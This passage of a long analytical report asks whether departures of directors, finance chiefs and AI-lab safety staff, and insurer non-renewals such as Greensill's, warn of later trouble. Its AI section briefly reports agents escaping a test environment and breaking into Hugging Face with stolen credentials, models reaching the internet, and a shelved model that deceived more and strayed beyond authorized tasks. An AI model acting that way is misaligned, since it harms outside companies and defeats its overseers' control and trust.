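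When the researchers used only sudden deaths, the estimate was 3.6 points, nearly the same as for ordinary surprise departures, though again not distinguishable from zero. They defended their sample size partly by citing a study of share prices that had found clear effects with a similar number of director deaths. When they tested events separately, the estimates for restatements and lawsuits were small and negative, which favours the foresight explanation. The estimate for extreme falls in the share price was positive and marginally significant, and they acknowledged that they could not rule out the departures as a cause.

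The timing of the misconduct is better evidence. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz argued in *The dark side of outside directors* (2010), an earlier version of the study, that the false accounts behind a restatement or a fraud lawsuit usually date from when the director was still on the board. In those cases, the resignation cannot have caused the misstatement. That version used an older and larger sample of 30,421 departures between 1989 and 2004, and found that a restatement was almost 20% more likely after a surprise departure, and a fraud lawsuit 35% more likely.

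It also checked whether companies had fired the directors, by looking at those who left one company unexpectedly and joined another board in the sample within two years. Most of the results still held. These directors had moved from smaller, riskier companies to larger, more stable ones, so they are unlikely to have been dismissed for doing a bad job.

This pattern is also consistent with directors' incentives. An executive on the board who resigns usually loses a job, so it may be better to stay and try to fix the problem. An independent director who resigns loses a part-time fee, but one who stays risks extra meetings and a damaged reputation that makes other board seats harder to get. So the people with the least to lose by leaving may go when the company most needs them.

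Alpha Architect's *Go Before the Whistle Blows* summarises a study of outside directors' behaviour before frauds became public. Unexpected turnover among them was 19.49% at companies committing fraud and 12.31% at matched companies of similar size in the same industries. The likelihood ratio of about 1.6 is higher than those in the table, perhaps because the frauds were worse than the average bad event. Turnover was higher still when the fraud involved fabricated business. But because fraud is rare, an unexpected departure would raise the estimated probability that a company is committing it only to about 3%, if 2% of comparable companies were doing so.

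In *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle*, Jezer-Morton reports that Desmond Tsang, one of the researchers, said the directors seemed to "elect to walk away" instead of fixing the problem. The researchers inferred this motive from the pattern of exits because they did not interview any directors.

### The reasons directors give

Directors who leave because they expect trouble have good reasons to keep quiet about it. They may own shares in the company, do business with it or want seats on other boards. Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018) found in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* that directors were more likely to resign when the company's future performance was weak, and that they tended to hide this by giving harmless reasons that nobody could check. Investors reacted negatively to the resignations, but not strongly enough. In an earlier version, they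 reported that companies tended to have poor results both before and after a resignation when the director gave a vague reason or none.

Official filings almost never mention dissent. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations* (Eckstein and Granov, 2024) covers 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024. Companies attributed only four of them, about 0.1%, to a disagreement, and the public had often heard about the conflict already. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found the same pattern in a smaller set of announcements, where only two of about 160 surprise departures were attributed to a disagreement. They also mention a 2009 survey in which 26% of directors who had left a board, or planned to, gave worries about their liability or reputation as a reason. Such worries are not the same as disagreement, but the gap between 26%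 and 0.1% is too wide for the filings to be a full account.

One of the silent cases was at Meta, which is now an AI developer. Peter Thiel left its board in 2022, and the company's filing mentioned no disagreement. The press later reported that Thiel had objected to Meta's spending on the metaverse, its virtual-world project, at a board meeting before leaving. Tesla's chief accounting officer, Dave Morton, also left without a public complaint in 2018, after less than a month in the job. The press reported soon afterwards that Morton had felt ignored over a plan to take the company private.

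Eckstein and Granov argue that both law and etiquette discourage directors from resigning in protest. Two Delaware rulings from 2013 left directors unsure whether doing so could make them personally liable for abandoning their duties, and directors who protest also get a reputation as troublemakers. A forecaster should therefore give little weight to a polite explanation for an exit, and more to its timing and whether any routine cause fits that timing.

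### Finance chiefs

The chief financial officer (CFO) knows more about a company's accounts than almost any director, but a CFO's exit is harder to interpret because the loss can itself cause reporting problems. McVay and Rabier (2025), in *How Resilient Are Firms’ Financial Reporting Processes to the Sudden Loss*, studied companies whose CFO died suddenly. The chance of a late filing or a later restatement doubled in the following year. The harm was greater at complex companies, and smaller at those with strong financial controls and highly educated employees. Sudden deaths of chief executives had no such effect on reporting.

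These CFOs died, so they could not have been leaving to escape trouble, and here the loss itself caused it. It makes sense that a CFO's death would matter more to the accounts than a director's, because a CFO runs the reporting process every day, while the typical board that lost a director had ten members. Sarah McVay explained in Foster School of Business' *Financial Fallout* that when a CFO retires with notice there is typically very little effect, since the company has time to prepare a successor. So when a CFO leaves abruptly, outsiders should check whether the successor already knew the books.

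Ordinary CFO turnover is a weak signal of trouble. According to figures cited in CFO Brew's *Accounting shortage may contribute to CFO turnover* (2024), in the year to June 2024 the CFO changed at 28% of US-listed companies that reported material weaknesses and at 22% of those that reported none, a ratio of about 1.3. Some of those CFOs probably lost their jobs because of the weakness, so their exits came too late to serve as a warning.

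Audit Analytics' *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements* (2011) has the same problem. About 24% of companies lost a CFO or an auditor in a given year, compared with 37% of companies that restated their accounts, a ratio of about 1.5. But the period examined ran from three months before the restatement to nine months after it, so most of it came after investors had heard the bad news.

### Audit committees and ordinary staff

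*More than solely reactive* (Liu, Huang and Huang) compared companies that restated their accounts with companies that did not, from 2004 to 2020. Members of the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts and deals with the auditor, left the restating companies more often in all four periods studied: before the misstatement, while it was happening, during the investigation and after the announcement. The departures before the misstatement are puzzling because there was nothing yet to discover. Perhaps these directors disliked how managers behaved, or perhaps the errors happened because experienced overseers had left.

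Internal auditors, employees who check a company's books and controls, also seem to leave early. Shen's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Labor Market Outcomes of Restatements for Corporate Accountants*, used LinkedIn profiles to track accountants at companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2014. Accountants left more often once the restatement was public, and their promotion prospects got worse. Senior internal auditors, whatever their motives, were already leaving at a higher rate before the announcement, and their promotion prospects did not suffer.

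Turnover across the whole accounting department can also be a warning. *Accounting-employee flows and financial reporting quality* separates churning, in which a company keeps losing and replacing staff, from net growth or shrinkage of the department, and finds that churning had the clearest link to the quality of the accounts. University at Buffalo (2026) reported that churning predicted later reporting problems, most strongly where the accounting was complex or qualified accountants were scarce. The researchers suggested that investors could track it through sites such as LinkedIn. Like a CFO's sudden death, churning may cause errors simply because new people know the books less well.

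Departures among employees in general give almost no signal. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting and the Consequences for Employees* (Choi and Gipper, 2019) combined US Census data with enforcement cases and found that, during and after the fraud, employees left fraudulent companies at a 12% higher rate than they left similar companies. If 20 of every 100 employees would normally leave in a year, about 22 would leave at a fraudulent company. The fraudulent companies also grew while the fraud lasted, so they would have seemed to be doing well to an outsider who watched only the total number of employees.

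Much staff turnover follows bad news or is part of ordinary business. The Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* describes a study of 735 large US companies from 2013 to 2020, where people left after regulators imposed penalties. Li, Lourie and colleagues, in *Employee turnover and firm performance*, found that high turnover was followed by lower profitability and slower sales growth in the next quarter, especially at small and young companies. This pattern is useful to investors but is not evidence of misconduct.

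What employees write may be more informative than whether they leave. According to *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, some employees have private information while misconduct is happening, and employees' ratings of their employer helped predict misconduct better than financial data alone. This agrees with Hirschman's view that voice carries more detail than exit.

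### Who are the counterparts at an AI developer?

AI developers have directors and finance chiefs like other large companies, so the evidence on both applies fairly directly to their finances and to shareholder lawsuits against them. The evidence is easier to use for listed companies, because their proxy statements give directors' ages, committee seats and attendance problems, which is most of the information needed for the surprise test. Meta and Alphabet publish proxy statements, though an Alphabet director's resignation might have nothing to do with AI. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq only in November 2026, so outsiders have no series of its proxy statements to compare, and OpenAI doesn't have to publish any while it stays private.

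At AI developers, the closest counterparts to internal auditors are the employees who test models, investigate incidents and run security. Their job is to find faults in their employer's work, and they see the results before the board does. Shen's finding is a reason to watch for departures among them, but only by analogy. A restatement is a public, dated admission of error, so accounting researchers can count who left before it. AI developers have no standard way of publicly admitting that a model was less safe than they had claimed.

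A head of safety or security is more like a finance chief, because the work may suffer as soon as that person leaves. If the comparison holds, a developer with written procedures and a capable deputy should cope better than one that relied on a single person. Outsiders should then ask who took over and how quickly.

The hardest part to apply to AI developers is separating surprise departures from routine ones. Retirement explains a large share of directors' departures, but few AI researchers are near retirement age. Their routine reasons for leaving are more likely to be a better offer, a finished project or newly vested shares, and outsiders often can't see these. A forecaster who can't tell surprise departures from routine ones has to count them all, and among directors that total did not predict restatements, lawsuits or crashes.

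## What have departures from AI developers revealed so far?

Outsiders can rarely tell which departures from AI developers are surprises. But many people who left have publicly explained why, which company directors almost never do, so outsiders can compare their complaints with what came to light later. Most of the complaints concern unsafe AI systems. A few concern legal trouble or military use, and no prominent complaint concerns a developer's finances.

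### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

At least seven people who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) left OpenAI between November 2023 and May 2024, according to The Decoder, which drew on Vox's reporting. Five resigned, and OpenAI dismissed the other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. The count depends on how safety work is defined, since one of the five, Cullen O'Keefe, worked on policy and law rather than technical safety.

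The two most senior people to leave were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. They led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Sutskever had taken part in the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, so his departure surprised few people. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked even some of the team. Aaronson was due to finish a two-year leave at OpenAI that summer. An outsider counting lost safety staff could easily have included him, although his leave had ended as scheduled.

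Leike announced his exit from OpenAI with the words "I resigned" and explained it three days later. He wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", or computing power, as Lawfare noted. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, so someone with the right records could check his complaint. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had more to do. The company then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

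A dismissal can look very different after the employee gives their account, as Aschenbrenner's case shows. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that he was fired for allegedly leaking information. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent the board a memo about weak security, that HR had given him a formal warning for it, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was a reason for firing him. OpenAI also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denies.

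Other departing employees took months to explain themselves. William Saunders resigned in February 2024, when OpenAI's exit terms discouraged criticism, and at first declined to comment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April, said that about 14 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety had gone by August. He could not speak for all of them, but he suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

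Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left that October after more than six years. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, he thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, so his concern was not specific to OpenAI. He left on friendly terms because he wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his new work, though it disbanded his team. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, then resigned too. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported that she cited Brundage's exit and unsettling changes over the previous year. Because his exit helped prompt hers, the two are weaker evidence than two independent warnings would be.

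In October 2024, former OpenAI researcher Suchir Balaji argued that the company's use of copyrighted text did not qualify as fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without permission. Fortune (2024) reported his allegation that ChatGPT could replace some of the content on sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and had reduced their traffic. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over copyright ten months earlier, so investors already knew about the dispute when Balaji added an insider's argument.

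### Early 2026

Senior people left Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within days of one another in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) noted that their reasons varied but described a common pattern of people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethics, which fits some of them better than others.

Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page letter on February 9 warning that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote of pressure at Anthropic to set aside what matters most but gave no example, so outsiders had nothing to check and the company had little to rebut.

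Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, explained her resignation in a New York Times essay. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT, where users confide things they might tell nobody else. Her criticism was specific, but OpenAI had already announced the advertisements and promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Two xAI co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, posted warm farewells when they left and made no complaint about safety. SpaceX had just bought xAI, and founders often leave after a takeover.

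In March, Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI, where she had led hardware and robotics operations since November 2024. She was worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons after the company agreed to supply its models to the Pentagon, according to *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, The Next Web (2026) reported. Altman had announced the agreement himself, so the public already knew about it and learned from Kalinowski only how strongly one senior manager objected. Her job leading robotics would not necessarily have given her access to the contract.

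OpenAI also kept losing the people who ran its safety work. Gizmodo traced the departures from Leike and Brundage to Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage. In February 2026, OpenAI disbanded another safety group, Mission Alignment, and made its leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July. Johannes Heidecke, who ran several safety teams, left within days, and OpenAI put Mia Glaese, a vice president, in charge of those teams. OpenAI disclosed a serious failure to contain its own AI agents that same month, so neither July exit could have given the public much warning of it.

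### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced his resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. That work would have shown him how fast models were improving and how both companies talked about that progress, but it would have given him less direct knowledge of how they tested finished models for danger.

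*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces in full a post by the researcher, Coxon, who wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He accused both of racing towards AI that can improve itself. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press.

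Two senior researchers still at Anthropic then publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods for nudging them towards better behavior. Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

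These endorsements make Coxon's account of opinion inside Anthropic much more credible, because Hubinger and Marks had jobs to lose and no grievance to justify. They also make the resignation a weaker signal. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed even though they agreed about the danger, probably because they disagreed about whether someone in their position does more good inside the company or outside it. From a resignation alone, outsiders can learn where the researcher expects to do more good, but they can't infer that the people who remain are less worried.

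### David Robinson and three dismissals

David Robinson published his reasons for leaving OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. He had left the week before, according to a company spokesperson quoted in Yicai's *OpenAI安全系统团队负责人辞职* (2026). News outlets disagreed about what his job had been. Yicai called him the head of the safety systems team, and Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* called him an engineer. Josh Marshall pointed out in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* that he was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. His team wrote the documents that explain each model and its risks to the public.

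In three and a half years, Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. He would have seen how much time the company allowed for safety work on those launches.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule. The company "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, releasing products, finding the faults and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this works while mistakes are small enough to learn from, but that more capable models make mistakes too harmful. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants, which rely on layers of backup so that one person's error can't cause a disaster. He criticized the whole industry, but wrote that OpenAI in particular was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought it needed. OpenAI answered that it was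 tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Two days before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Korbak said his managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, an evaluator OpenAI had brought in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' joint letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had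 fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The reasoning about costly signals doesn't apply to a dismissal, because the employee did not choose to give anything up. People who have lost their jobs also have a motive to present the loss as a matter of principle. The dismissals are therefore better evidence of OpenAI's limits on sharing information than of how dangerous its models are.

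### Did the exits come before the trouble?

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within about a week, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also escaped a test and gained access to real computer systems.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Nolan reported that ten days later OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. The pause may not have covered that kind of training.

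A second, broader pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It ran from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During this pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal described more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

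The table sets each exit that named a definite problem against independent evidence of it.

| Exit | Problem named | Independent evidence | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weak security at OpenAI | Press report in July 2024 of a break-in the year before | His complaint, by weeks |
| Leike, 2024 | Too little computing power for safety research | Fortune report in May 2024 that his team never got what OpenAI had promised | His complaint, by days |
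| Balaji, 2024 | Use of copyrighted text | Lawsuits from 2023 | The evidence |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI's own announcement | The evidence |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | Military use | OpenAI's own announcement | The evidence |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Reckless race to build self-improving AI | Break-outs disclosed in July, first pause in August | The evidence |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Too little care between launches | The same events, the second pause and the shelved model | The evidence |
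| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Threats to the monitoring of AI | Concern in September that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor | The evidence |

Two of the eight told the public about a problem before anyone else confirmed it. Leike is the clearest case, because Fortune reported within days that his team had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2% instead of the promised 20%, and on the oldest hardware. The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that Aschenbrenner had then sent a memo to the board. Both men described problems at OpenAI that they had dealt with at work.

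Leike described a shortage of resources that might make an accident more likely, and Aschenbrenner spoke after the break-in had happened. None of the people in the table predicted that OpenAI's agents would attack another company or that a research model would reach the internet. The charge that OpenAI neglected safety for products fits what happened two years later, but it was broad enough to fit many other failures.

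Coxon almost certainly did not foresee OpenAI's second pause or its shelving of a model, although he resigned 12 days before the pause and 20 days before news of the shelved model. He had moved to Anthropic and had no obvious access to OpenAI's latest models, and his post was about the race between companies. Trouble was also so frequent that almost any resignation would have seemed well timed. Of the 58 days from August 1 to September 27, 55 (95%) were followed within 30 days by OpenAI announcing the first pause, beginning the second or shelving the model.

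Robinson left during the second pause or within days of its end, when the incidents he cited were already public. His exit therefore gave no early warning of those incidents, though it could still prove to be an early warning of others. The shelved model is mixed evidence for his argument. It deceived more than its predecessors, which suggests that the danger was growing, but a company that cared only about speed would not have stopped the launch, as OpenAI did.

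Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic comes closest to testing whether exits predict accidents. Before Coxon, departing researchers had directed their public criticism mostly at OpenAI, as Nolan noted, and Anthropic had largely escaped it. If those exits were a good predictor of which developer would lose control of its models, OpenAI should have done noticeably worse, but both companies reported break-outs in the same summer. The test is very weak because it covers only two companies, and OpenAI's incident may have been more serious. Still, it suggests that two years of resignations did little to show which company would have an accident.

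### Ordinary reasons to leave

People leave AI companies constantly, and most never write publicly about it. *OpenAI's Executive Exodus and the Organizational Cost of Safety Culture Failure* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, cites a Business Insider count that OpenAI had lost twelve executives in 2026, and treats the departures and the Hugging Face attack as evidence of the same cultural failure. The count can't support that claim unless we also know how many executives OpenAI has, how many leave similar companies in a normal year, and how many of the twelve had anything to do with safety. Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff within months in 2024 is more informative because it accounts for the size of the group. Ordinary turnover can't easily explain a loss that large, though the figure comes from a critic of the company.

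Rivals also recruit aggressively. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after leaving OpenAI, and Sutskever announced a new company the month after he left. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start it in 2021. A good job elsewhere makes leaving easier, so a departure is a weaker warning sign when the person has one. It is still some evidence when a researcher with offers from every developer chooses one known for caution, as Leike did. But that choice is a judgment about which company is better, and a researcher can prefer Anthropic to OpenAI without thinking that either is safe.

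Money can lead staff to leave earlier or later than they otherwise would. Those who have just sold shares can afford to resign on principle or stop working, and OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. An upcoming stock market listing gives staff a reason to wait. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October 2026, at a value that could approach $2 trillion, when Coxon left in early September. Someone thinking only about money would probably have stayed a little longer, though how much Coxon gave up depends on how many of his shares had already vested.

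Burnout is harder to separate from danger. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that colleagues used words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the work on self-improving models. Exhausted people leave more often and may take a darker view of their employer. But the pace that exhausts them can also lead to mistakes, as Robinson complained. An exit caused by overwork may therefore be some evidence of a safety problem, even if the person leaving never mentions safety.

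Reorganizations give people another reason to leave. In August 2026, OpenAI split the work of its Preparedness team, which had planned for extreme risks from AI models, among several other groups. According to Calcalist, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said this would bring safety closer to model development. Robinson, who had led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, left about a month later. He did not give the change as his reason, but people may well be readier to leave when their company has just rearranged their projects. In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team after the team's two leaders had left. Their exits may have weakened safety work as well as signaling that it was weak.

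### Who resigns on principle

A developer that hires more people who worry about AI can have more public resignations than a less careful competitor. Suppose one developer employs 20 people who would resign in public if they decided it was reckless, and another employs 2. In a given year, each of them has a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion at a careful company and a 30% chance at a careless one. If the first developer is careful and the second careless, the first can expect 2 public resignations and the second 0.6, so the careful developer would look more than three times as bad by this measure.

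Resignations over safety are hard to compare across AI developers because the developers hire different kinds of people. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff started or joined the company because they thought AI was dangerous, so a resignation over that danger is less surprising there than at a developer that hires few such people. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI barely appear in the record of these resignations. Their staff may have had less to complain about, or the people inclined to complain may never have joined.

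Comparing a developer with its own past avoids part of this problem, but the mix of staff changes too. Each wave of principled exits leaves fewer people who would resign the next time. If OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16, about half as many public resignations in the following year would have reflected the same level of worry, but an outsider counting them would have seen an improvement.

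Robinson is a partial exception to this selection effect. Marshall reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 as a skeptic of catastrophic risk and became persuaded over three years there that he could not dismiss it. People who changed their minds are better witnesses than people who arrived convinced. But Marshall also suspected that someone who works at a company for three years absorbs many of its assumptions. Many people at AI developers think catastrophe is possible, so either evidence or his colleagues may have persuaded Robinson.

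### Inside knowledge or public opinion?

Leike's departure is the main evidence that these exits are informative. He knew something that outsiders didn't, disclosed it at some personal sacrifice, and journalists later found figures that supported what he said. Robinson had closely observed 12 launches, and his complaint about haste is something that a person in his job would notice but that would not appear in a safety report.

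Coxon and the colleagues who backed him added evidence about what insiders believe. Coxon says executives sound more frightened in private than in public. If he is right, they are not exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, as skeptics have long suspected. Marks's remark about senior employees is also evidence against the idea that alarm comes mainly from junior staff who don't see the whole picture. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from a published safety report.

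However, nearly everything that the 2026 leavers said about the technology was already public. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers, many of them still in their jobs, had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and at 10%, close to Hubinger's figure, when asked about losing control of advanced AI. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had already dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. Within weeks of Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan.

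The first case is stronger for the exits of 2024, and the second for those of 2026. Leike's complaint was a reason to think worse of OpenAI in particular. Coxon accused two companies at once, and much of what Robinson wrote applied to the whole industry, so their warnings are better evidence that building advanced AI is dangerous than that one developer is more dangerous than another. Their warnings are also easy to overcount. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. A forecaster who had already taken the July break-outs into account had little reason to raise an estimate again because far more people were now talking about them.

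## Do insurers know enough for a non-renewal to be a warning?

People who leave AI developers often explain why, but they rarely lose money if they are wrong. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a client, through claims or lost premiums, so they have reason to judge carefully. However, they usually know much less about a client than its auditors or employees do. A non-renewal, an insurer's decision not to continue a policy when it expires, is a warning only if the insurer learned something about that particular client. The evidence on whether insurers do concerns unpaid debts, hacking and lawsuits against directors, not unsafe AI systems.

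### How an underwriter learns about a client

An underwriter decides which clients an insurer accepts and on what terms, usually starting from a proposal form that the client fills in. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) examined 24 such forms from UK and US insurers for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Applicants describe their own security on these forms.

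Underwriters also look at past claims, which reveal a lot about a fleet of delivery vans, because accidents are frequent, but little about a loss that happens to a company once in decades. Many cyber insurers therefore also scan the client's systems from the internet. A scan can show outdated software or an exposed login page, but not whether administrators share a password or anyone reads the security alerts. For large policies, underwriters may question managers or ask for a security firm's report.

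An underwriter with doubts about a client can raise the price, cut the limit (the most the policy will pay), exclude one kind of loss, or decline to renew. The first three let the insurer keep the client on safer terms, so non-renewal makes sense mainly when no acceptable price would cover the risk or when the insurer can't work out what to charge. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applied, and in the second case the non-renewal is evidence only that the insurer was unsure.

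An insurer can also leave easily, because many policies last a year and it only has to let one expire. Like an auditor with little to lose by resigning, it may drop sound clients as well as troubled ones.

### Greensill Capital

Greensill Capital was a London finance company. When a supplier sold goods to a buyer who would pay months later, Greensill paid the supplier immediately, at a small discount, and collected the full price from the buyer when it fell due. It bundled these debts into securities and sold them to investors, mainly to four Credit Suisse funds holding about $10 billion of clients' money. Credit insurance was supposed to cover most of the debts if the buyers didn't pay.

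According to the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA (2023), Credit Suisse described the funds to clients as low-risk, although it let Greensill choose the debts and arrange the insurance. The funds later began buying claims from Greensill on sales that had not yet happened, some of them involving companies of doubtful creditworthiness.

Greensill's most important cover came from Insurance Australia Limited, which had delegated the underwriting to an agency, Bond & Credit Company (BCC). The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine bought BCC in April 2019. BCC had 24 employees when Tokio Marine announced the purchase, yet it wrote more than A$10 billion of policies for Greensill, Insurance Journal reported from court documents.

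| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2020 | BCC's staff receive instructions to take on no new Greensill business and extend no policies | The insurers |
| July 8, 2020 | BCC dismisses Greg Brereton, its head of trade credit | The insurers |
| July 29, 2020 | Tokio Marine tells Greensill's broker, Marsh, that it can't renew | The insurers and Marsh |
| September 1, 2020 | Tokio Marine gives Greensill written notice of non-renewal | The insurers and Greensill |
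| March 1, 2021 | A court refuses to force a renewal, cover for $4.6 billion lapses, and Credit Suisse freezes its funds | The public, within days |
| By March 9, 2021 | Greensill files for insolvency | The public |

Greensill applied to the court at 4:15 p.m. on the day its cover was due to end. It argued that the September letter had arrived too late for the policy's 180-day notice period. Justice James Stevenson refused, partly because Greensill had known the underwriters' position for six months, according to Dyson (2021).

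The insurers stopped taking new Greensill business 277 days before the cover lapsed and gave written notice 181 days before. Most outsiders got almost no warning, because the news broke as the company was failing. Even a US listed company, which has to report losing its auditor, doesn't have to file a notice when an insurance policy expires on its stated date.

Investors who relied on the cover may have known a little more. Lex Greensill, the company's founder, told a UK parliamentary committee that Marsh sent them constant updates, so they learned when the cover would end as soon as Greensill did (Treasury Committee's *Lessons from Greensill Capital* (2021)). But every policy has an end date, and an investor can't tell from the date whether the insurer intends to renew.

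White Oak, a US investment firm that bought Greensill's securities, accused the broker Marsh of repeatedly assuring it that the policies were in force after Marsh had learned that a key insurer might cancel. A Marsh executive wrote in a 2020 email that the situation showed "a frightening absence of corporate governance". Another refused to tell a bank that the policies were "in force and fully effective", replying, "Lex, I can't send those words." Marsh settled the case on undisclosed terms (Sellers, *Marsh McLennan settles giant lawsuit*). So Marsh had serious doubts months before the collapse, and White Oak's lawyers argued that it did not share them with outside investors (Bloomberg Law, *Private Credit Firm Seeks Millions Back From Greensill Demise*, 2025).

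### The first reason and the later one

In its July letter, Tokio Marine gave a reason that seemed to have little to do with Greensill's business. It was investigating whether an individual had the authority to take on risk for Insurance Australia. BCC had dismissed Brereton for exceeding his authority. A reader might have blamed poor management at the insurer. The resignation of the audit firm BF Borgers similarly revealed almost nothing about its clients.

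The allegations against Greensill came later. Lawyers for Insurance Australia claimed that Greensill companies had made "false statements" about the debts they were insuring, according to a report by the administrators of Greensill's German bank (described in Basquill's *Uncovered*). In April 2022, Tokio Marine accused Greensill of obtaining cover by fraud since at least late 2018 and declared the policies void from the start (Intelligent Insurer's *Tokio Marine accuses Greensill of fraud; disavows all insurance covers* (2022)).

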